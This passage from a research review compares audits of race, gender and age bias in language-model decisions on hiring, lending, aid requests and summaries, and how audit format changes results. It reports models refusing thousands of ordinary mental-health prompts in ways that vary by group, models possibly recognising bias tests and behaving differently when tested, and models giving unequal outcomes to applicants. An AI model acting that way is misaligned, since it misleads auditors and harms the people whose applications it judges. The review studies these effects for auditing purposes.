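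The recruitment and law scores also measure different things. The recruitment score counts changed decisions on matched résumés, including changes that cancel out between groups, while the law score compares accuracy on real cases that may differ in difficulty. Some of the other scores do not measure a gap between groups. The misleading cues in the second medical dataset, such as a colleague's mistaken opinion, account for DeepSeek's lowest score, 0.08. The free-text chatbot score uses average sentiment and toxicity over all prompts, and its formula rewards negative sentiment although the results table treats positive sentiment as better. Correcting the sign lowers LLaMA 8B's best chatbot score from 0.78 to about 0.45.

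Each score is relative to the other models, so it can change even if the model's own decisions stay the same. DeepSeek changed 17.5% of its recruitment decisions and scored 0.51. If Mekky and colleagues had left out the three LLaMA models, the same 17.5% would have scored 0.13. An employer could not use either score to decide whether DeepSeek is fair enough to deploy.

Their claim that harm weighting changes the ranking rests on an error. The column labelled "naive unweighted" should be the plain average of the twelve scores, but it repeats the BBQ score multiplied by 100. They report that GPT-4.1 drops from second place to fourth under harm weighting, though their table puts it fifth. GPT-4.1 is second on BBQ but already fifth on the plain average, so the weighting doesn't change its rank. When the column is corrected, only two pairs of models trade places under harm weighting: o4-mini with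 GPT-4.1-mini, and LLaMA 1B with LLaMA 8B.

So the published comparison is between one benchmark, BBQ, and a weighted average of twelve datasets. Their rank correlation is 0.71 across the eight models, but only 0.1 across the five stronger ones. A buyer could have used BBQ to rule out the small LLaMA models, but it would have been little help in choosing among the rest.

### How narrow a use is

In *HALF*, the clearest evidence for separate audits comes from two datasets in the same domain. In one, the model has to name the sources of stress in a message, and in the other, the most likely cause of the mental health problem behind a post. For both, Mekky and colleagues added the writer's group to the prompt and measured the change in accuracy. When the writer was a minor, LLaMA 8B's accuracy fell by 34.7 points on the first task but rose by 1.4 on the second. LLaMA 3B's fell by 35.5 points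 and rose by 2.2.

Most of the fall came from refusals. LLaMA 8B refused over 9,900 prompts on the first task, and an empty answer counts as wrong. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to inconsistent safety filters, not demographic bias, but note that the refusals discriminate in effect because how often the model responds depends on the group. A hiring audit would be unlikely to find this problem, and a "mental health" audit might miss it too if it used only the second dataset.

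A use can be narrower still. In education, eight models chose among five explanations of a topic, first as a teacher choosing for a learner of a stated gender and ethnicity, then as that learner. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest gender bias of the eight in the student's role and the second smallest in the teacher's. The rank correlation between the two roles across all eight models is −0.38. In news summaries, Claude 4 had the least gendered wording but the most bias in the names it invented.

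These reversals support the view that a general score hides a lot, but they also make it harder to audit each use separately. If a change of role reorders the models as much as a change of domain does, an auditor cannot cover "education" with one test. A low correlation between two domains also doesn't establish that the domains caused it, since two measures within a single domain may correlate just as poorly.

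### Decisions compared with summaries

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, avoided part of this problem by giving the models the same texts in two uses. They worked with the Dutch employment and social security agency, which was interested in whether it could use such models responsibly. Their 70 texts each describe a request, such as a mortgage application or a petition for parole, with arguments for and against. They varied the person's age, gender and background, with gender and background either stated or suggested by a name, and ran the texts in English and Dutch on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

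In the first use, the model answered yes or no, and Huijzer and Chen recorded the probability of "yes". In the second, it summarized the request. A script then removed words that revealed the person's group, and the model answered the same yes-or-no question from the summary. If the model had chosen or worded the facts less favourably for one group, the answers based on the summaries should show it.

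When the text stated gender and background, both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. For GPT-4o in Dutch, the probability of "yes" was 3.7 points higher for African Americans than for European Americans across all 70 requests. The gap was 19.5 points among requests where the answer was not nearly certain, but there were only 10 of these. GPT-3.5's largest gender gap, also in Dutch, was 10.6 points on 19 such requests.

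These gaps almost disappeared in the summaries. Neither gender nor background had a significant effect in either model or either language. The only significant effect was that of age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and Huijzer and Chen suspect it arose by chance because they ran so many comparisons.

An audit of the decisions would therefore have overstated the bias in the summaries, and an audit of the summaries would have cleared models that treat groups differently when making decisions. This is strong evidence against clearing a model for one use based on an audit of another, because the texts, groups and models stayed the same. The result does not show that summaries are safe to use in a decision. The test removed the group words before the second decision, but a caseworker's summary would normally keep the applicant's name, and a model that read the name could show the same gap as before.

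Changing the language mattered less than changing the use. Huijzer and Chen found broadly similar patterns in English and Dutch, although the gaps were generally larger in Dutch. The similarity may not extend to languages from more distant cultures, since Le Jeune and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes are usually specific to one language or cultural region.

Averaged over both models and languages, the gender gap was 2.1 points across all requests, 5.4 in finance and 6.1 in personal and educational matters. The larger gap in finance is weak evidence for testing finance separately, because the comparison rests on 11 finance requests and 7 personal and educational ones. Averages over so few requests vary more by chance, so small categories tend to show larger gaps even if the model treats every kind of request alike.

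### What separate audits cost

Huijzer and Chen's study gives an idea of the work involved. It varied 70 requests across 36 combinations of age, gender and background, five ways of conveying each combination, and two languages, which produced 25,200 prompts for a single task. Testing different instructions for reducing bias brought the totals to 151,200 prompts for decisions and 176,400 for summaries.

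Running a model that many times may be affordable, but someone also has to write realistic cases and decide what a fair output would be. Huijzer and Chen started from an existing set of requests that 405 people had helped to refine, and still had to adapt, translate and check them. Even then, the model was nearly certain of its answer on between 41 and 60 of the 70 requests, depending on the model, language and cue, so those requests could show little about bias. Tools that generate cases for a particular use can do some of the writing, but auditors still have to check that the cases are realistic and are close enough calls that the answer could go either way.

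Auditors who cover many uses on a limited budget have to test each one less thoroughly. Mekky and colleagues cut BBQ's 58,000 ambiguous questions to 1,001 to save money, which left 91 for each category. With 91 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Separate audits are also hard to compare. Suppose one employer reports that its model changes 9% of decisions when a résumé states the applicant's group, and another reports 17% for a different model. The difference could come from the models, the jobs or the number of borderline applicants. Mekky and colleagues' common scale was meant to make different uses comparable, but it left out the absolute size of the bias, which a regulator or an employer needs to know.

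The developer of a general-purpose model cannot audit every use, because it cannot list them all in advance. If it leaves the audits to its customers, small firms may lack the data and staff to run them. Firms that hire for similar jobs could share an audit, but they would then be relying on its results to transfer from one firm's use to another's.

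## The case that the form of the audit drives the result

Advocates of a fixed list and advocates of separate audits both attribute a group gap to the model, the task or both. But auditors also choose how to ask the question, and that choice may explain why their findings conflict. Lukk explains the opposite results of Gaebler and colleagues and Salinas and colleagues this way, along with similar conflicts across a longer list of earlier audits.

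The earlier audits cannot show whether format drives the result, because they also differed in their models, applications, cues and measures. Their results also don't split consistently by format. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that researchers who showed models one applicant at a time have reported both favouritism towards minorities and penalties against them. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that a model could favour some groups when it compared candidates and penalize them when it set salaries one at a time, the opposite of the pattern Lukk later reported. Testing Lukk's explanation requires an experiment that varies only the format.

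### Four formats and two kinds of presentation

Most audits of decisions use one of four formats.

| Format | What the model does | How auditors express the group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Scores one case, often from 1 to 5 | Difference in average score |
| Decide | Answers yes or no to one case | Difference in approval rate |
| Rank | Puts several cases in order | Difference in average position |
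| Allocate | Divides a fixed sum among several cases | Difference in average amount |

A model that rates cases can give everyone a 4, but in a strict ranking or a division of money, a better result for one person means a worse result for another.

When a prompt contains several cases, the auditor also chooses how visible the comparison is. A transparent audit shows the same case several times under different names, so the name is the only thing left to compare. A disguised audit gives each group a different case within a prompt and balances them over several prompts. Lukk used this arrangement for race:

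| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, request 1 | Black, request 2 | Hispanic, request 3 | Asian, request 4 |
| 2 | Black, request 3 | White, request 4 | Asian, request 1 | Hispanic, request 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, request 4 | Asian, request 3 | White, request 2 | Black, request 1 |
| 4 | Asian, request 2 | Hispanic, request 1 | Black, request 4 | White, request 3 |

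Each group appears once with each request and once in each position. If request 1 is the most moving of the four, every group benefits from it equally, so the auditor can still compare group averages across the four prompts.

### The reversal in requests for aid

Lukk's benchmark, FairFund-Bench, contains 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, based on 15 hand-written scenarios. Each scenario has five versions with different causes of need, and each version appears under names that signal four races and two genders. Lukk had 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate the requests from 1 to 5, rank them, and divide $10,000 among them. The table compares each group with White claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive figures mean the models favoured the group.

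| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The same models favoured minorities when rating claimants and penalized some of them when ranking claimants. But only Asian claimants clearly gained in the ratings and clearly lost in the rankings. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings but did not fall behind, and the penalty for Hispanic claimants could be zero. The gaps are also small, since 0.067 positions is about one place in every 15 rankings.

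The contrast was larger when models divided money, this time between transparent and disguised prompts. In transparent prompts, where the requests differed only in the names, the median model split the $10,000 equally every time. In disguised prompts, it did so in 2% of cases for race and 28% for gender. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 in transparent prompts to $121 in disguised ones, and the average gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

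Some of that increase could be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring which group it favoured, so random differences don't cancel out. If the amounts varied with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, 120 disguised prompts per model would produce an average gap of about $60 between any two groups by chance alone. An equal split leaves no room for such variation, so chance adds much less to the transparent figure than to the disguised one.

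The stated cause of need affected the amount given far more than the name did. In one request for rent, the claimant has lost the use of a car because of an accident, engine trouble they had put off checking, or a drink-driving crash, depending on the version. On average, models gave $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause than to those who had caused it themselves, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatized cause such as drink-driving. Taking responsibility and seeking help added $795 to a stigmatized request. Without Grok 4.20, whose increase of $3,508 was several times any other model's, the figure was about $590.

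These effects ran in the same direction in ratings, rankings and allocations for nearly every model. A change of format can therefore reverse a gap of a few hundredths of a point but leave a strong preference intact.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 name-free profiles for each task from an existing benchmark, AgentFairBench, and added Lukk's 40 names. Five models, none of which Lukk had tested, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. The experiments, including follow-ups, used 40,726 requests. The models were not asked to divide money, the format that had the largest effect in Lukk's study, so that effect remains untested in these tasks.

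The main test, chosen before any data were collected, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changes between rating and ranking. The gap changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The plan also included 36 comparisons, covering three tasks, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each against White applicants, and women against men). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

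A non-significant result can mean that there is no gap or that the study was too small to find it. The main test, for instance, could have missed a reversal as large as Lukk's. To tell the two apart, Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests, in which researchers fix a margin and check whether the data exclude a gap that large. They took their margins from Lukk's results, which showed an advantage of 0.090 rating points for Black claimants and a penalty of 0.067 ranking positions for Asian claimants.

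In the hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, and the test ruled out an advantage above 0.084. That limit is only just inside the margin, so a rating advantage about half the size Lukk found remains plausible. The lending estimate was almost the same, at 0.045 points (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074), and would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. In triage the gap was close to zero. The advantage may also depend on whether the models reason before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of them do so, in a check they describe as exploratory, the two models' combined hiring advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

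The rankings were less precise. After seeing the first hiring result, from 150 sets of four applicants, Vohra and Ravikiran added another 600 sets for hiring but none for the other tasks. An equivalence test excludes a gap of 0.067 positions only if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.067 and 0.067:

- 90% interval = estimate ± 1.645 × standard error
- hiring: 0.008 ± 0.044, or −0.036 to 0.052
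- lending: estimate ± 0.077
- triage: estimate ± 0.137

The hiring interval fits within the margin. The lending and triage intervals are too wide to fit even if their estimates were exactly zero. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore rule out a ranking penalty of the published size only in hiring. In lending and triage, they neither find such a penalty nor rule it out.

Even the hiring result is narrow. The estimate from the enlarged sample compares Black and White applicants, but the 0.067 margin is the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants in the aid rankings. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, and there is still no equally precise hiring test for Asian applicants.

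Planted controls give a second check on whether the method can detect bias. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted disparities of known size into the triage rankings and tried to recover them. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either result from zero. The controls therefore show that the method can detect large disparities, but not that it can detect the small ones in dispute.

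Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's aid requests to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than White ones, close to Lukk's 0.067, and Black claimants scored 0.193 rating points higher. Both gaps are in the same direction as the originals, but neither is distinguishable from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the aid requests produces the reversal.

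### Forced rankings and permitted ties

The two studies also handled ties differently. Lukk asked for a rank for each request and did not mention ties, so an answer that gave two people the same rank counted as invalid. Some models gave ties anyway, in 6.8% of transparent prompts about race and 13.6% of those about gender. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and their models gave them in every transparent prompt. They acknowledge that forcing a choice may explain part of Lukk's reversal, but they did not run a forced-choice version for comparison.

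The tie rule probably isn't the whole explanation. In disguised prompts, models almost never gave ties in either study, yet the Asian penalty in Lukk's data was larger there (0.075 positions) than in transparent prompts (0.050). It may matter more that Lukk wrote scenarios meant to be roughly interchangeable, while Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings mixed profiles of four quality levels. When one applicant is plainly stronger than another, a name is unlikely to change the order.

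In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested forced choices and ties directly. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and added short passages about activities and interests that hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) then compared each résumé with a version that lacked the passage.

When the models had to choose a résumé, they overwhelmingly picked the first one. The selection-rate ratio of the other groups to Anglo applicants was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the time and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. In a separate test, the models scored résumés one at a time, and any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

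Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, but Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, see forced choices as a way to expose preferences that don't appear when models judge people separately. They rewrote existing bias benchmarks so that the same content appeared either as a yes-or-no question about one group or as a choice between two. They measured the gap between groups on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment.

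Marcuzzi and colleagues tested models on a benchmark where the model chooses who receives an advantage. Llama 3.1 70B had a gender gap of 0.00 when it considered women and men separately, but a gap of 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose between them, which means it chose the woman about 88% of the time. They asked every question with the options in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option would have cancelled out. When they added a neutral answer, models gave fewer definite answers, but those were still skewed.

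A neutral answer can also hide a measurable bias. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited decision models, which return a choice and its probability instead of text. Jev, a commercial decision model, chose "unknown" for 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, but the small probability it assigned to named groups leaned towards the stereotype.

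Both readings can be right, because they answer different practical questions. If an employer has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, it has to reject one, and an auditor needs to know which. If the employer can interview both, and the model would rate them as tied, the model's hidden preference does no harm.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that the difference between the two formats disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the answer. That fits the contrast between Lukk's interchangeable requests and Vohra and Ravikiran's unequal profiles. It may also explain why some hiring audits are less sensitive to format. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) first had models compare two applicants for a vacancy, then had them rate one applicant from 1 to 10. The results were qualitatively similar, and in both formats age bias shifted slightly in the same direction after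 the final stages of training.

### Equal treatment when the test is obvious

Lukk also disagrees with Vohra and Ravikiran about why models treat people equally in transparent prompts. The models in Lukk's study split the money equally when only race or gender varied, but did so in 3% of transparent prompts in which the cause of need varied. Lukk concluded that equal splitting is specific to demographic comparisons and suggested that models may recognize a bias test and respond in a socially desirable way.

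Vohra and Ravikiran added transparent rankings in which all four names came from the same group and the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied the applicants in all of these rankings too, so equal treatment isn't specific to race and gender. This is consistent with Lukk's data, because a drink-driving crash may affect who seems to deserve help, whereas a hobby gives no reason to prefer one job applicant to another. The models may treat people alike when they detect no relevant difference, a possibility Lukk also raises.

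Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models recognize these tests by showing each model its earlier prompt in a new session and asking what the prompt was for. They asked once as a multiple-choice question, with a test of fairness or demographic bias as one of the options, and once as an open question. The table shows how often the models called the prompt a fairness or bias test.

| Ranking prompt | Multiple choice | Open question |
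|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The second and fourth rows contain no demographic comparison, so every positive answer there is a false alarm. The multiple-choice format clearly prompted many of these false alarms, since models labeled 74% of the fourth-row prompts as fairness tests when given that option but only 5% when asked an open question. On the open question, models almost never recognized the disguised audits as fairness tests.

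The first two rows also show why this experiment can't explain the ties. Whenever the applications were identical, the models tied the applicants and also recognized a test, so either the identical content or the recognition could be responsible. The models gave their answers about recognizing a test when asked after the ranking, which does not establish that they had considered the purpose of the prompt while ranking.

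Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, changed how test-like a prompt looked without asking models about its purpose. They gave six open models prompts about physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they". Some prompts included an instruction of the kind found in benchmarks, and some mentioned gender. They measured the shift between two versions as:

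- shift = half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they"

If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 20% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. The average shift was around 0.5 for most of the models. More test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published benchmarks, the bias scores changed significantly and in some cases reversed.

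Part of that shift comes from changing the question from the first word that comes to mind to the first "gendered pronoun", which would change a person's answer too. Models could also have learned from their training data that text resembling a bias test usually continues in gender-neutral language. This would produce the same result without any awareness of being tested, and Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that models have such awareness. Either way, auditors face a similar practical problem, because a model's behaviour on a prompt that looks like a test may not match its behaviour on a real application.

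### Order, wording and the assignment of names

Some effects of format have nothing to do with how a model treats groups. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, applicants who came first in the prompt gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The two differ by 0.045, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so they could not establish that order matters more than race or gender. The comparison favours demographic effects because the largest of twelve noisy estimates is usually too high.

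The order in which groups appear can create a group gap if an auditor uses only one order, but not in a balanced audit, where every group comes first equally often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model included for comparison, answered yes to almost every pair, so it identified the stereotypical sentence 100% of the time when that sentence came first and 0.5% of the time when it came second. An auditor who used only one order would have reported one of these two figures.

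On the BBQ questions, swapping the first two answers changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and the category. Repeating the questions in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of choices, so chance cannot explain the effect. Von, the model that never changed its choice, ignores option order by design. A single fixed order would therefore distort comparisons between models as well as between groups. The usual remedy is to run both orders, which doubles the number of prompts. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), for example, ran every comparison between two job applicants in both orders and counted a tie as half a win.

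Wording has a smaller effect. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) gave eight models 200 statements that contained stereotypes and asked in several equivalent ways whether they agreed. The answer changed at least once in 10.5% of cases when the question was worded three different ways, and in 6.3% when the same question was asked three times. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore ordinary inconsistency.

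Changing the type of task had a larger effect. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of benchmark question and compared every pair of models. In 9 of the 28 pairs, the model that was less biased on one kind of question was more biased on another, and five of these reversals were statistically clear. This is evidence that rankings of models by bias don't transfer across tasks, but the study measured agreement with stereotypes, not decisions about applicants.

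They also compared ways to allocate 200 responses per model. When an auditor used a single prompt template, the estimate of the model's average score across all the templates was off by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the 200 responses at random over many templates cut the error to 1.9 points. An auditor can therefore test a model in several formats without collecting more responses, although each format then gets fewer cases.

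Vohra and Ravikiran's wording test shows how easily an auditor can create a false gap. They reworded the hiring instructions and had the models rate a subset of applications again. With one new wording, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than White applicants, a larger gap than any in the main study, but the wording did not cause it.

Their schedule dealt names to applications in a repeating pattern, so each application received only some of the names. For example, if an auditor deals eight names to four applications in turn, application 1 always gets names 1 and 5. If both are White names and application 1 is strong, White applicants will look better on average. In the real schedule, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, and those with White names averaged 3.39. Black applicants started 0.43 points behind because of the applications they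 were assigned.

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by only −0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number of names from each group, and the change was 0.01 points. The main experiment had avoided this imbalance by pairing every application with every name.

### How far the form decides the verdict

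Vohra and Ravikiran's title overstates their results. Their main finding, no significant gap, was the same for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. It also held when the models submitted decisions through a software function instead of in text, where the gap in hiring decisions was 1.5 percentage points (interval −1.2 to 4.2). Their best evidence for the title is that transparent rankings produced only ties, which would have hidden any bias that appears when applicants differ.

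Other studies give the claim more support, but mainly when the model has little or no relevant information to choose between the options. Chen and Xiao, Marcuzzi and colleagues, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues all found large effects of format under those conditions. When the cases differed in ways that affected the model's choices, as with Lukk's causes of need, its preference held in every format.

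The output an auditor asks for can also matter, even within hiring. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate a salary, list suitable jobs and write a recommendation for the same résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 1% to 3%, but the job lists differed only slightly in how managerial they were. The résumés described men and women in different words, which accounts for part of the salary gap.

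An auditor who has a model rank job applicants but make yes-or-no decisions on loans cannot attribute a difference between the results to the tasks, because the format also changed. Mekky and colleagues' comparison of recruitment with law has the same problem. Isolating the effect of the task requires using the same format for both tasks. Clearing a model for use requires testing it in the format in which it will make decisions, and that may mean running a separate audit.

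## Whether race and gender gaps found in hiring reappear in lending and other decisions

A researcher would ideally test whether a hiring audit's results predict gaps in lending by giving one model both tasks and keeping the demographic cue, the format and the share of close calls the same. Most audits cover only one task, so comparing hiring with lending usually means comparing studies that differ in several ways.

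The three positions imply different results when hiring is compared with lending. If a gap comes from the model, it should favor the same group in both. If it comes from what the model is used for, it could shrink or reverse in lending. If it comes from the form of the audit, the results of two hiring audits could differ as much as those of a hiring audit and a lending audit.

### Seventy decisions put to one model

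Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, including job offers, mortgages, work visas, parole and organ transplants. A language model wrote a paragraph about each case, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. Every combination of these produced 9,450 prompts. The researchers recorded the probability of "yes", which they intended to be the good outcome for the person in every case, and compared groups by log odds:

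- log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes"
- discrimination score = average log odds for a group − average log odds for the baseline, a 60-year-old white man

Gaps in log odds are easier to compare across tasks than gaps in percentage points, which are necessarily small when a decision is nearly certain. A score of 0.5 would raise the chance of approval from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%.

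Claude favoured women, non-binary people and minorities, and disfavoured people over 60. These gaps mostly had the same direction from one decision to the next. Claude almost always scored Black people above white people, and almost never scored older people above younger ones. Rewriting the questions as bulleted lists, in emotional language or with typos changed the size of the gaps but not their direction. When names conveyed race and gender, the gaps were much smaller, and the gap for Black people was not statistically significant.

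This suggests that the direction of a gap transfers across an unusually wide range of decisions. But the 70 cases differ mainly in topic. Each is a short prose passage ending in a question, whereas an employer would supply a résumé and a lender financial figures.

Some of the cases were also faulty. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excluded five of the 70. In two of the five, "yes" was bad for the person because it meant blocking their calls or permanently suspending their account. These two barely affect an average over 70 cases, but anyone comparing individual decisions would mistake a penalty in either one for favouritism.

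Huijzer and Chen adapted the same 70 cases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and found that both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. This result therefore extends the pattern to two more models, but not to new tasks.

### Hiring audits that disagree

Even within hiring, audits have produced different results about which groups models favor. The eight models that Gaebler and colleagues tested generally rated women and minority candidates for teaching jobs above men and white candidates. For GPT-3.5, the result held when the researchers supplied only the résumé, and when they changed the school district from a racially diverse one in Texas to a mostly white one in West Virginia. They still concluded that auditors need to test models for each application.

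*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) gave five models much less information. The models had to write an email telling an applicant whether they had been accepted, without being told the outcome. The prompt contained a first name and, in some versions, a job title and a phrase such as "somewhat qualified". A text classifier then sorted over two million emails into acceptances and rejections.

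The highest and lowest acceptance rates among six groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. An and colleagues' figures show Hispanic men faring worst in only three of the five models, although they write that this result was uniform. When the rates for men and women are averaged, Black applicants' acceptance rate was about 1 point higher than white applicants' in three models, and 1.6 and 0.4 points lower in the other two.

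The stated qualification could matter more than the choice of model. With no qualification in the prompt, Mistral 7B accepted 77.3% of white women and 76.5% of white men, a gap of less than 1 point in favour of women. When the prompt called them "somewhat qualified", it accepted 42.9% of the women and 52.8% of the men, a gap of about 10 points in favour of men.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone screen for real job postings. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5, the only model in the set from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443:

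- gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would no longer be significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

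Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' later rounds of training caused it. But their evidence about the earlier generation is weak because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5, which favoured minorities when rating teachers. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured minorities in Tamkin and colleagues' study. The results for the 13 later models are more convincing, and suggest that models released from 2024 to early 2026 rarely penalize Black names when screening short profiles.

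*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a test of ten models on real résumés in healthcare, finance and construction. Seven were biased against men in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 showed significant bias in all three, which adds to the conflicting results for that model.

The largest changes within hiring came from adding context. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen 111 real IT résumés under names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the gaps were about 2 points or less. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture. When the company was Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the experiments, average gaps reached 12 points, and whenever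 context created a gap, it favoured Black applicants and women.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they deleted it. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini reasoned before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who used the short prompt would have cleared these models for hiring, but that result would not have held once an employer added its own details.

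### Mortgage audits that favour white applicants

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. The prompt listed figures such as income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio, with the applicant's race on a separate line. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect.

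In a study by Bowen and colleagues, all eight models suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five approved them significantly less often. Two of the other three, both versions of Llama 3, approved almost everyone, which left little room for an approval gap. When the researchers replaced the stated race with a name, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points but still favoured white applicants. They found no significant gap between men and women, so the advantage for women found in many hiring audits did not reappear here.

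Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, varied the applicant's neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and gave four small open models two versions of each. One version described the real neighbourhood, and the other described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

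Three of the four models clearly denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application more often. The average gap was 12.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a finance-adapted variant of it, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. The largest single gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

An auditor who counted only approvals would have missed a disparity in Mistral's reasons for denial. When Mistral denied both the Hispanic-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions of a New York application, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones. Applicants cannot easily contest or fix a problem labelled "Other".

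The design may have enlarged the approval gaps. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, and Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps for riskier loans. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format that did not match the ones Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral were trained on.

### Who benefits in each task

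| Task | Study | Models released | Who did better | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kinds of decision | Tamkin and colleagues | 2023 | Women, minorities, younger people | Measured in log odds |
| Teacher hiring | Gaebler and colleagues | 2023–24 | Women, minorities | Moderate |
| Hiring emails | An and colleagues | 2023 | Depends on the model | 1.6 to 3.8 points between best and worst group |
| Phone screens | Gao and colleagues | 2023 | White applicants, men | About 2 points |
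| Phone screens | Gao and colleagues | 2024–26 | Black applicants and women, or no clear gap | Up to 3.0 for race, 5.8 for gender |
| IT hiring | Karvonen and Marks | 2024–25 | Black applicants, women | Up to 12 points |
| Mortgages | Bowen and colleagues | 2023–24 | White applicants | 8.5 points in GPT-4 Turbo |
| Mortgages | Agarwal and colleagues | 2024 onwards | Applicants in white neighbourhoods | Up to 20.6 points |

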